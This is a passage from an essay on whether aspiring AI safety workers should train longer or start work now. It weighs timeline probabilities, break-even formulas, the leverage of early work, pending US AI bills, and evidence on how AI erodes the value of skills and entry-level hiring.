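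The multiplier could be much lower than three. At 1.2, the 15 points before 2029 become 18, and the two plans tie. tlevin adapted the figure of three from an internal survey on a slightly different question and said that it was "quite possibly" totally wrong. Even if it is, anyone who thinks early work is just a quarter more valuable would reach the same conclusion about this degree. tlevin is on a four-year leave of absence from a master's and will probably not go back.

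The multiplier should also depend on the job. Outreach to school and college students loses much of its value if AI arrives early, as Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* also notes, so its multiplier should be below one.

### When one large number decides the answer

A first-year university student published a calculation that seems to overwhelmingly favour training. The student compared sprinting into technical research with staying at university to build foundations, and thought short and medium timelines were about equally likely. The student estimated that the sprint would achieve 5 units of impact if timelines were short and 2 if they were medium, while the slower plan would achieve 0 and 50. On average, the sprint is worth 3.5 units and the slower plan 25.

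Someone 80% confident in short timelines would still choose the slower plan, which has an expected value of 10, compared with 4.4 for the sprint. The sprint becomes the better choice only at about 91% confidence. The undergraduate thought nobody should be that confident about something so uncertain, and concluded that people should bet on the world where they have the most leverage.

Almost all of this comes from the figure of 50, which means the slower plan does 25 times as much good as the sprint in the medium scenario. If the figures there were instead 10 for the slower plan and 4 for the sprint, training would still make the person two and a half times as useful, a large gain by most standards. But the sprint would be the better plan if short timelines were more than 55% likely. At even odds, the slower plan would score 5 and the sprint 4.5.

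In general, the sprint is the better choice when the odds of short timelines are higher than the slower plan's advantage in the medium scenario divided by the sprint's advantage in the short one. That ratio is 48 to 5 in the original example and 6 to 5 in the altered one.

The undergraduate said that the numbers were made up and that readers should try their own. A 25-fold difference is not absurd for someone who has just begun a first degree and might do field-building work that compounds. It would be surprising for the student with two offers, who has already finished most of a master's in computer science and might be hired after one fellowship. If a reader's own calculation strongly favors training, it is worth checking whether the result depends on a multiple this large, and whether the reader knows anyone whose career has shown one.

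*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* recommends a similar exercise, which its author used with people who had just come to believe in short timelines and wanted to drop everything. Each person writes down how likely AGI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042, the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date, and how much each plan would reduce the risk. They then multiply each plan's impact by the probability of its date and work towards the plan with the highest result (the "argmax").

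Taken literally, this method ignores what a plan achieves if AI comes at a different time than the plan assumes. In the altered example, it would leave out the 4 units that the sprint earns in the medium scenario, so the sprint would win only above 67% instead of 55%. The author partly allows for this by suggesting that people blend elements of different plans. Scoring every plan in every scenario would be more accurate, but it takes nine estimates instead of three. The extra accuracy matters most if Greenblatt is right that work aimed at an early arrival usually stays useful when AI is late.

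### The best year to aim for

What a person contributes in a year is their ability multiplied by the leverage of that year's work. This product peaks when ability is growing at the same percentage rate as leverage is falling. Todd's rule on the 80,000 Hours podcast, to aim for the year when rising ability crosses falling leverage, is not quite right, because the point where the two curves cross does not determine when their product is highest.

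Suppose, as an invented example, that ability after t years is 1 + 0.5t and leverage is e^(−0.2t). Both start at 1, so the curves cross at year 0, and by Todd's rule the person should aim to have their impact immediately. But the product of ability and leverage keeps rising until year 3, when it peaks at 1.37. Ability is then 2.5 and growing by 0.5 a year, or 20%, the same rate at which leverage is falling. The product drops below its starting value shortly after year 8.

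The crossing point also depends on the choice of units. If leverage started at 2 instead of 1, the curves would cross a little after year 1, but the peak would stay at year 3. Todd was speaking informally and may have meant that the growth rates cross, which would be correct.

Missing the peak by a little makes very little difference. In the example, every year from 2 to 5 gives at least 93% of the maximum, so it would not be worth agonising over whether to aim for 2030 or 2031.

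The same reasoning can be used to decide when to stop training. If ability grows only during training and then stays constant, and the hazard rate is 0.2, total expected impact is highest after three years of training. A person should keep training as long as another year would raise their ability by a larger percentage than the hazard rate, and then start work. If leverage is also falling, they should add its yearly rate of decline to the hazard rate.

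That standard is hard to meet at today's shorter timelines. American workers' pay typically grows 3.3% a year between ages 25 and 34. If pay is any guide to ability, that growth would not justify waiting even at a hazard rate of 0.05, though training that opens up a new kind of job might.

### What the formulas leave out

All these formulas leave out what people learn at work. If the student would become 50% better during four years in a safety job, then at a hazard rate of 0.2, four years of training would have to make them at least 173% better than they are today, instead of 123%.

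In a career with promotions, the loss from delaying entry to train depends heavily on the level at which the trained person enters. Lawsen, replying to Todd, thought a doctorate mostly replaces the most junior years of a career rather than pushing the whole career back. In the example with five levels, a person who spent four years on a doctorate and entered at the second level would lose 4 units out of 484, less than 1%. If they had to start at the bottom, they would not reach the top level before AI arrived and would lose 324 units, or two-thirds.

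Doctoral students also produce research. Lawsen considers a doctorate closer to an entry-level research job than to more years of school, although American programmes often begin with a year or two of classes. His examples are Alex Turner's thesis and a paper Collin Burns wrote in the second year of a doctorate. If a student does useful safety research at half the rate they would in a job, the break-even gain in the hazard-rate formula halves, from 123% to 61% for four years at a hazard rate of 0.2. This reduction applies only if the supervisor lets the student work on safety, which Lawsen warns is not guaranteed.

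Training can also fail. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* treats an attempt to enter the field as a gamble, in which a person on a sabbatical either gets a job before the time runs out or returns to their old one. A degree is also a gamble. If it has a 50% chance of doubling someone's contribution and otherwise adds nothing, the expected gain to compare with the break-even gain is 50%.

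People can change their plans each year, but the formulas treat the choice as final. In the earlier example, AI arrives in either three years or 20. If it became clear after one year which was true, a person who had started the four-year course could drop out in the short scenario and work for the remaining two years. Their break-even gain compared with simply working would then fall from 44% to 31%.

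But a person who started work could also switch, by working for a year and beginning the degree only if AI turned out to be far away. In this example, that plan is the best choice if the gain is between 27% and 100%. Below 27%, it is better never to train, and above 100%, it is better to start the degree immediately.

This relies on two generous assumptions. The first is that the doctoral place will still be available. Lawsen pointed out that dropping out of a doctorate is easier than getting into one, which is a reason to accept a place that might not be offered again. The second is that a year will bring clear evidence. Forecasters may still disagree in 2028, and people who learn that timelines were short only when AGI arrives will be too late to switch. People who learn that AI is further off will still have time to change plans. Lawsen thought this difference pushed people towards acting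 as if timelines were short, but was unsure which choice the ability to change plans favoured overall.

What people do also affects how much they learn about their prospects. A commenter on *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* warned that revisiting a plan often achieves little if the plan produces no new evidence. In a three-month research fellowship, the student would learn something about whether they are good at safety research and so improve their estimate of g, which a year of general coursework might not do.

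Finally, work may still matter after transformative AI arrives. Lawsen thought it unlikely that such work would be worth nothing, especially under the fairly modest definition of AGI that Metaculus used. In Greenblatt's figures, 40% of the importance falls after 2036. Suppose, in the case with two scenarios, that everyone has a 20-year career and each year after AI arrives counts for a quarter as much as a year before it. A person who trained for four years could then still contribute in the short scenario, and the break-even gain would fall from 44% to 36%. If those later years counted in full, it would be 25%, as in any ordinary 20-year career. These lower figures apply only if AI has not made the trained person's skills worthless by then.

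## Whether work counts for more if AI arrives early

The master's degree in tlevin's example stopped being worthwhile once work in the earliest scenarios counted for about a quarter more. That extra weight assumes such work has more leverage. Leverage is how much a year of a person's work changes the outcome compared with the same work in another year or scenario. People in AI safety often argue that leverage is highest if AI arrives soon. In 2014, Toby Ord gave an influential argument that most direct work should wait.

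### Ord's five considerations

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord asked when work to reduce existential risks does the most good. Existential risks are threats of human extinction or of some equally permanent disaster. Ord found one reason to work later and four to work sooner.

The reason for delay is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the less people can tell what form it will take or what would help. Ord imagined someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learns that another risk mattered more, that policy work would have achieved more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. That person did nothing foolish, but could have used the same effort better by waiting ten years.

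Course setting, which means working out what to do and switching to it, is best done early because a movement wastes effort for as long as it works on the wrong things. Ord's example was a movement that trains specialists for one risk when it needs people who could work on any risk.

Self-improvement is also most valuable early, since there is more time to use the result. Ord's examples are degrees, better time management and political influence, but he limits the point to gains that last and need little upkeep. An organisation can improve itself too, for instance by making its collapse less likely.

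Growth is work that produces more work later. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred later hours, though he expected this to level off once the people most likely to be interested had joined. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or fall apart.

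Finally, some work has serial depth, meaning that its stages must be done in order. If a safety method depends on a long chain of discoveries, hiring many more people in the last year will not make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this consideration. Examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

Ord cited a survey of 174 experts in which the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. With 25 to 35 years to go, he recommended spending more of the next decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving more of the research on specific risks until later decades. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. He still wanted some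 early research, to test whether the risks were credible and to win academic respect. He suggested that career advice might shift over the decades from movement building to gathering flexible resources and then to specialist technical work.

### Now that the decade has passed

Ord's decade ended in mid-2024, so on his schedule the field should be turning towards direct research. Nearsightedness has probably weakened the most. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, it will probably resemble systems that researchers can already study. They had nothing comparable in 2014, because large language models and the transformer design behind them are less than ten years old, as Ord notes in *Broad timelines*.

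The case for self-improvement has also weakened, at least for long courses. A student who started a five-year doctorate in 2014 and trusted the survey could expect about 20 years to use it. The student with two offers would have about six years, going by Ord's current median estimate of 2038. Serial depth, by contrast, has become more pressing. If a line of research needs two years to mature and AI arrives in 2029, somebody has to begin it by 2027.

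All this assumes that AGI is closer now than it seemed in 2014. Someone who accepts the expert panel's median of 2050 expects AGI in 24 years, about as far off as it seemed to Ord in 2014, so most of his advice from then still applies. But even they can see more clearly than anyone could in 2014 what kind of system to worry about.

### The argument from scarce labour

Ord later added a note to the paper accepting a further argument for early research and crediting it to Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) pointed out that many people will have a chance to work on a risk that arrives late, but only those working now can do anything about one that arrives soon.

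His model starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. If the difficulty could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, each doubling of total effort helps about equally, as in the argument for joining a small field. One extra year of work then raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work people will do before the deadline. The value of working on an early arrival (S) relative to a late one (L) is

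(p_S/p_L) × (n_S/n_L) × (r_L/r_S)

The first ratio compares the probabilities of the two scenarios. The second compares how well people can aim today's work at each, a consideration Ord calls nearsightedness. The third compares the total effort each problem will receive.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to compare AI arriving "soon", within 20 years of 2015, with AI arriving "later", in the following 50. Their median estimate was that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one. The two factors that make up leverage had medians of 1.5 and 10, so work on the early scenario had 15 times the leverage. Multiplying all three medians gives 3.3, which means that work on the early scenario came out about three times as valuable. But individual estimates varied so much that multiplying the lowest ones gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153.

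In a second model, work done today attracts more work later, so a 1% increase in everything done so far remains a 1% increase permanently. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received, rather than on total future effort. With the median estimate for that ratio, work on the early scenario is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, times as valuable as work on the later one. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. Direct research fits the first model better, while recruitment is closer to the second.

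### How fast the field grows

The strength of the argument from scarce labour depends on the assumed growth in effort. In an online exchange about academic careers, one participant estimated that the problem might receive almost 1,000 times as much total effort if AI took 20 years rather than five. That would require effort to grow by nearly 60% a year for 15 years.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably be spending more now. It cites a rough estimate that effective altruist funding grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. That rate was a poor guide to what came next, because the FTX Foundation, one of the funders the paper names, collapsed in November 2022. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. If the total amount of safety work grew by 25% a year, it would be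 about 28 times as large after 20 years as after five. At 10%, it would be about four times as large.

A person who starts now would also have four times as many working years in the longer scenario. By Cotton-Barratt's 1/x rule, their whole career would have about seven times as much effect in the short scenario at 25% growth, and about the same effect in both at 10%. If they needed two years to become useful, they would have three productive years in the short scenario and 18 in the long one, and at 10% growth they would achieve more if AI came late. These career totals matter for choosing which scenario to prepare for, but a year of unnecessary training would still reduce their impact more in the short scenario, provided they could have done useful work in that year.

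### Weak institutions and hopeless cases

Ryan Greenblatt thinks short timelines have more leverage, and he gives two reasons besides scarce labour. He thinks it is easier to design work for a world that still looks like today's. He also expects more risk if AI comes soon, and thinks most kinds of work achieve more in riskier worlds. There is much more room to lower a 40% chance of disaster than a 2% chance, which can fall by at most two percentage points.

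But greater danger doesn't always make extra work more valuable. Suppose that solving alignment will take between 10,000 and 10 million researcher-years, with each order of magnitude equally likely. An extra year of work then raises the chance of solving it in time ten times as much if the field would otherwise complete 20,000 years before AI arrives as it does if the field would complete 200,000. But if the field can complete only 5,000, the extra year does nothing. The participant who expected 1,000 times as much effort allowed for something like this. They guessed that less competition made work about 20 times as valuable for each decade earlier that AI arrived, then halved the figure because the problem would be harder to solve in time. Another participant guessed three to five times per decade.

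Weak institutions could make safety work count for more in some ways and less in others. If companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, Forethought expects no binding international agreements on transformative AI and no major US government investment in safety research. A good plan could then make an unusual difference because few others would exist. But it would be harder to find a regulator or treaty body able to carry it out, and many projects would have too little time to show results.

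### Who can use the leverage

Forethought's research note also estimates how good the future would be if people kept control of AI, depending on whether AI research is automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. This matters because preventing an AI takeover is worth more if what follows is better. Its two authors thought a very early arrival made it more likely that a few people would seize power, while a late one made it more likely that authoritarian governments would control much of the future. By their estimates, a future without AI takeover is worth about 30–50% more if AI arrives in 2035 than in 2027. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to cut it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good.

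These estimates are very rough. Assuming the world had avoided several other disasters, one author gave a 57% chance that people with good enough values would hold power in the 2027 scenario, and the other gave 16%. They wrote that they might have reversed the ranking of short and medium timelines on a different day. Still, their threshold is low enough that a strong version of the scarce-labour argument would easily exceed it.

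Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start immediately have more leverage in scenarios where AI arrives sooner. It suggests that funders focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because money is harder to spend well quickly. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, it tentatively favours a focus on still longer timelines, because those efforts only matter if humanity first avoids an AI takeover.

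The student is not yet among those with the strongest reason to focus on an early arrival. If a fellowship ended in September 2027, they would have about three months before Forethought's earliest date, and might spend them applying for jobs. The best reason to doubt the premise in a newcomer's case is that someone who cannot yet do the work cannot use leverage of 15. This objection is even stronger for the doctorate.

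### Research adds up, but decisions have dates

The value of alignment research depends mostly on how much useful work people finish before transformative AI arrives. A result from 2027 is as good as one from 2029 if developers can use both, and slightly better if other researchers build on the earlier one. A person who misses a year of research loses roughly a year of results.

In policy, the loss can be much larger or close to nothing. If lawmakers settle a question in 2027, what someone knows in 2029 may not matter. But a quiet year before the decision may make no difference if the person is in the right office when lawmakers decide. How much influence someone has depends less on how many people work in the field than on whether a lawmaker trusts them at that point.

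The US Congress offers an example. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals on the table in early December, none of them law. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on matters that a few lines of text can change:

- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
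- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let a federal agency limit how fast capabilities grow, which in effect includes the power to ban fully automated AI research.

A congressional aide who understands automated research could help a great deal while members negotiate that last clause, but a better-qualified person who arrives a year later might find the wording fixed. The chance can pass quickly. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the original FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks last summer, less time than the student's fellowship would take. A weak law could also end the opportunity early. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, warned in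 October that a draft the company was circulating might forestall stronger regulation later.

But newcomers who miss the drafting of these bills need not give up on policy. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its measures would start 18 months later, in September 2028, and the government would need evaluators by then. It might want to hire someone who had spent a year in the meantime learning to test models. But in November the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. If it does, those measures would start too late to govern its arrival, and only powers available almost at once, such as the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders to halt a model, would be of much use.

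### Evidence that could narrow the disagreement

A yearly count of the people and money in AI safety would show whether the field is growing by 10% or 60% a year, and so whether an extra researcher is a few times or hundreds of times as valuable if AI arrives early rather than late. Alignment research, policy and recruitment would need separate counts, since they may grow at very different rates.

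Researchers could test nearsightedness by sampling safety papers from 2016 and 2021 and asking AI companies which ones influenced their current methods. If the older papers had little influence, that would support Ord's caution about working on distant scenarios. If later methods were built on them, serial depth would deserve more weight than he gave it.

For policy, researchers could trace clauses in recent AI laws back to the people who proposed them, and record how long each had worked in the field and how they became involved. The sample should include failed bills too, or the study would find only people whose timing happened to be good. If most of the influential people had entered the field within the previous year, newcomers would have much more reason to hurry than if most had spent ten years earning promotions.

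The transition happens only once, so it will be much harder to learn whether another year of work could still change the outcome if AI arrives in 2028. Cotton-Barratt thought people could at least narrow their estimates by sharing the reasons behind them. His own figures came from five to eight colleagues per question, and the exercise would be easy to repeat with a few hundred people who now work in the field.

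## Which skills and credentials keep their value as AI improves

Someone who trains until 2029 benefits only if the training still gives them an advantage afterwards. The break-even figures for a delay are based on the assumption that this advantage lasts until transformative AI arrives. But AI systems are learning many of the same skills, so the advantage may shrink well before then. Skill depreciation is the rate at which it shrinks. Some skills will probably lose value quickly, while others may become more valuable for a time.

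### Partial and full automation

Automating part of a job often makes the rest more valuable, as Benjamin Todd argues in 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* When cash machines spread through American banks in the 1990s, the number of clerks per branch fell from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened many more. Total clerk employment rose for two decades, and clerks spent their time talking to customers. Then online banking took over much more of the job, and employment is now falling.

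Radiologists still seem to be in the first stage. AI is good at routine image analysis, but researchers who followed 14 radiologists in Vancouver found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The number of radiologists employed in the United States rose from 29,530 in 2021 to 31,960 in 2023. Those figures predate today's models, so they are weak evidence about the next few years.

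Research jobs may follow the same pattern for a while. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies AI and its economic effects, estimated when AI would be able to do particular parts of their own job, such as rebuilding the web interface of an economic model. The researcher added that these dates were not a forecast of losing the job by early 2029.

Todd also uses that economic model, called GATE, to describe what might happen to human work as a whole. In one run he describes, AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them by the early 2030s. Average wages rise tenfold by about 2037, then crash to zero when AI takes over the last tasks. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages keep rising indefinitely. Everyone moves into that 1%, which becomes the bottleneck for the whole economy.

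Epoch AI is more cautious about such numbers, warning in its guide to the model that the results are not its own forecasts and that the quantities are much less reliable than the broad patterns. With the default settings, the model immediately devotes 20% of world output to developing AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, explains that the model assumes every task can eventually be automated and that software can fully replace human labour, even where the work would really need a robot. The crash at 100% therefore depends on the assumption that every task can be automated, and Todd's 99% case comes from changing that assumption.

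The technical paper *GATE* (2025) considers only two possibilities for workers whose tasks AI takes over. Either they all move smoothly to the remaining tasks, or they all leave work for good. In the 99% case, wages can rise for everybody only if people can move. A translator cannot quickly become an electrician, so a translator's pay could collapse even while average pay rises sharply.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) presents another economic model with a similar pattern but an earlier turning point. In the model, wages rise with automation at first but start to fall before AI can do everything, because displacing workers lowers wages more than productivity growth raises them. In a scenario where full automation takes five years, wages collapse as the economy approaches it. Wages can rise forever if enough very complex tasks remain to be automated.

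Both models support Todd's general point that the value of human skills depends on how much work is left for people to do, but neither can be used to predict when a safety researcher's skills will stop mattering. AI may automate research long before it automates plumbing, so a researcher's contribution could fall to almost nothing during what Todd calls a "golden age for labour".

### When the gain from training fades

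The break-even rule needs only a small change to include depreciation. Suppose training raises a person's yearly contribution by a fraction g when it ends, and this gain then fades at a rate δ, so that after s years it is ge^(−δs). With a hazard rate h and d years of training, the person can expect a total contribution of

e^(−hd) × [1/h + g/(h + δ)]

compared with 1/h for someone who starts work at once. Training wins if

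g > (e^(hd) − 1)(h + δ)/h

If the gain never fades, δ is zero and the rule reduces to the earlier one. Otherwise the required gain is larger by a factor of (h + δ)/h. The table shows invented examples with a hazard rate of 0.1, which means a median wait of seven years for transformative AI.

| Length of training | Gain never fades | Gain halves every 7 years (δ = 0.1) | Gain halves every 2.3 years (δ = 0.3) |
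|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| Two years | 22% | 44% | 89% |
| Five years | 65% | 130% | 259% |

To be worthwhile, a two-year course must make someone 22% better if the gain lasts, but 89% better if the gain fades at a rate of 0.3 a year. The formula understates the gain needed from long courses because it counts fading only from graduation. A doctoral student who learns a programming tool in 2027 may find it obsolete before finishing in 2032.

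Depreciation matters most to people who expect transformative AI to take a long time. At a hazard rate of 0.4, if the skill's value fades at 0.3 a year, the gain required to justify two years of training rises from 123% to 214%, which is less than double. At a hazard rate of 0.1, the same fading quadruples the required gain. Someone who agrees with Toby Ord's median of 2038 can expect more years in which to use a skill, though AI could learn it during those years.

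Most training teaches a mix of lasting and short-lived skills. If half the gain from a five-year doctorate lasted and the other half faded at 0.3 a year, then with a hazard rate of 0.1 the doctorate would have to make the student 104% better to break even. About 80% of the benefit would come from the half that lasted. When comparing courses, it therefore helps to ask which parts would still be useful several years after the course ends.

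A skill can also become more valuable as AI improves. If the gain from a two-year course grew by 5% a year instead of fading, the required gain would fall from 22% to 11%.

Skills can lose value even when AI can't do the whole job, because AI may help untrained people catch up. Althoff and Reichardt (2025) call this simplification and distinguish it from automation and from AI that makes existing workers more productive. Todd's example is ride-sharing apps, which made it much easier to become a taxi driver. The number of drivers tripled and their wages fell by about 20%. If an AI assistant let any competent programmer run a standard safety experiment, people who had spent two years learning to do so would lose most of their advantage over newcomers, although the field would benefit.

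### Four features of skills that gain value

Todd has tried to work out which skills AI will make more valuable. In 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, he describes four features to look for, each with an equivalent in economics:

- AI finds the skill hard (low substitution). This is most likely for open-ended work that takes years to succeed or fail and leaves little data to train on, such as setting a political strategy.
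- People need the skill to put AI to use (complementarity), as with directing AI agents and checking their work.
- The skill produces something people would want far more of if it were cheaper or better (elastic demand). People took many more taxis when the price fell, but nobody files extra tax returns because an accountant got cheaper.
- Other people find the skill hard to learn (inelastic supply), so its value can rise a long way before newcomers catch up.

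He recommends skills with at least two of these features. A tailor of bespoke suits has a craft that AI can't easily copy, but better AI doesn't increase the need for suits, so the tailor's pay should roughly keep pace with everyone's income. Someone who can design a reliable check on thousands of AI agents has a skill that people need more as the agents improve.

Testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour seems to do well by this standard. Each new model needs testing, and if tests became cheaper, regulators and companies could run far more of them. But demand for safety work depends on grants, laws and companies' willingness to pay, so cheaper research will not necessarily lead to more of it. If a funder wants a fixed number of reports each year and AI doubles each author's output, the funder could need only half as many authors.

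The first feature is the least secure. Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, wrote that AI could handle only software engineering tasks that take a person about an hour. Models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Todd warned that AI might surpass most people at long, messy tasks relatively soon. Even so, a student who chose a specialism in 2025 because AI was bad at it might already regret it.

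Todd also hopes that laws and preferences will keep people involved in some work that AI could do. Someone must take legal responsibility for certain decisions, and citizens may insist on human officials. These protections could outlast AI's technical weaknesses, but he recognizes that they might fail. Most couples would prefer live musicians at their wedding, yet most use a recording because it is much cheaper. People might likewise stop insisting on a human judge if an AI judge were nearly free, more accurate and demonstrably more impartial.

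The fourth feature conflicts with short timelines, because skills that take others years to learn usually take the student years too. Todd therefore looks for skills that are quick to learn relative to their value, and says that eight years of medical school is now a much riskier choice. People have the best chance of avoiding this conflict if they build on an unusual combination of skills they already have. A civil servant who knows how a ministry works and spends six months studying AI may have a skill set that neither a new graduate nor a machine-learning engineer could acquire as quickly.

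### Hiring of young workers

If AI is already reducing the value of some training, the effects should appear first among people who have little to offer besides their training. Some evidence from the United States supports this, as employers there seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than laying off staff.

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The report estimates that if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but there are only 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that employers never hired the missing workers. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level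 share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, but it hardly changed across the broader economy.

The 1.5 million figure depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. The researchers also point to higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), white-collar sectors began cutting jobs long before AI threatened to replace workers on a large scale, though their output kept growing. So AI is unlikely to explain the whole gap, especially in its first year or two.

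The figures may also cover few of the employers that interest people in AI safety. In June, Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) used "core white-collar" to mean finance, information, and professional and business services. If the November report used the same definition, it left out government and most universities.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups according to how many of their tasks language models could help with or do. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment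 in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three, compared with 15% lower a year earlier.

More experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the study finds no sign of widespread job losses. The decline among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where AI mostly complements workers, employment is flat or rising, which fits Todd's account of partial automation.

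The economists don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and employment in more and less exposed occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in their sample, which contains few very small firms. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), by the same economists, argues that interest rates do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately.

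*Frozen job ladder*, by economists at the Canadian bank RBC, interprets the American evidence differently. It concludes that firms are employing more experienced people while keeping the number of entry-level jobs flat. The disagreement matters less to job seekers than to economists, because graduates would face a smaller share of the openings either way. But if RBC is right, the 19% gap is not a sign that employers are getting rid of young staff.

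None of these studies measures how much training improves anyone's work on AI safety. They are more informative about whether people can still build skills in ordinary jobs first, as Richard Ngo recommended in 2019. The junior office jobs that used to provide this training now seem harder to get, and time spent looking for one further delays the start of safety work. If a slow search extended a planned two years of skill-building to two and a half, the required gain in the earlier example would rise from 89% to 114%.

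### What a person would still have

The five components of career capital will lose value at different rates. The skills most exposed are those a person can learn entirely from textbooks and written procedures. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, distinguishes this codified knowledge from tacit knowledge, gained through practice and mentorship. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and risen among experienced workers in those that rely on tacit knowledge. This favours learning from real work over another year of lectures, though experienced people may also be doing well for other reasons.

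Todd thinks AI may have raised the value of spending a month or two learning to code, because it makes coding quicker to learn and lets a beginner do more, but may have lowered the value of spending years on it. He advises future data scientists to concentrate on understanding analysis conceptually and worry less about carrying out the routine steps. The student with two offers can already program, so the part of a doctorate spent implementing standard methods would probably add little lasting value. Skill at choosing good research questions should keep its value longer, unless AI becomes able to do that too.

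Todd thinks four broader skills are likely to keep their value: management, operations, communications and knowing how to get things done in government. Even these include routine work that AI can do, such as drafting press releases, but an organisation still needs someone to decide what to say in public and someone journalists trust. Expertise can also gain value because experts will have to oversee AI systems, but the level that counts as expert rises as AI improves. Todd recommends developing expertise only to people who can reach the front of a field fast enough and stay there.

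AI can also shorten training by tutoring students. If a student could learn as much in one year with AI as in a two-year course, the required gain in the earlier example would fall from 89% to 42%. But people who use AI to finish their exercises may learn less. Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 software developers, most of them junior, learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was largest on questions about debugging.

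Some participants in the trial used the assistant to ask about concepts and still did well, while those who left the coding to it tended to do badly. They chose how to use it, so this comparison is weaker than the main one. The trial was small, and it tested people within minutes, so it didn't measure what they would remember after a year. It also didn't test whether the lost knowledge would matter to someone who always has an assistant. It probably would in AI safety, where people need to notice when an AI system's work is wrong.

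Connections should keep their value for as long as people make the decisions. 80,000 Hours describes Elena, a student on a technical degree who wanted to work on AI or pandemic policy. She drove to Washington one summer, slept on a friend's couch and met everyone she could for coffee. One meeting led to an internship, and at 21 she was working at the White House on pandemic prevention. Few people will do as well, but a student can do the same in one summer, and no AI model can attend the meetings in their place. However, an official's trust is worth much less after the official leaves, or if AI takes over the official's decisions.

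Credentials seem to be holding their value in the American job market so far. Recruiting Headlines' *Where Do College Degrees Still Matter in a “Skills-First” Job Market?* (2026) reports that 19.3% of jobs required at least a bachelor's degree in November 2025, up from 16.6% two years earlier but slightly below the pre-pandemic level. Some changes like this reflect which occupations are hiring. RBC found that people aged 22 to 27 with graduate degrees had a much higher share of employment in occupations exposed to AI than in 2022. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that roughly 85% of growing jobs require credentials or certifications, though much of that growth is in healthcare and construction.

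An employer or a law may still require a credential after the skill behind it has lost its value. A credential can also lose value while the skill is still useful. For example, published code used to be good evidence that its author could program, but AI can now write much of it, so employers will probably rely more on supervised tests, references and work they have seen a person do. A fellowship with a respected supervisor could provide such a reference in three months. For the student, who has nearly finished a master's degree, the RBC finding is at most a reason to complete it, and does not show that a doctorate would add anything.

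Character is harder to measure, and AI may make it matter more. 80,000 Hours expects small teams to direct large numbers of AI agents. If three people can do what once took a hundred, one member's dishonesty or poor judgement can do far more damage, and colleagues have more reason to choose someone they trust. People earn that trust by handling real responsibilities well, which is easier in a job than on a course. Because this takes time, someone who enters the field late may not have earned that trust when it is most needed.

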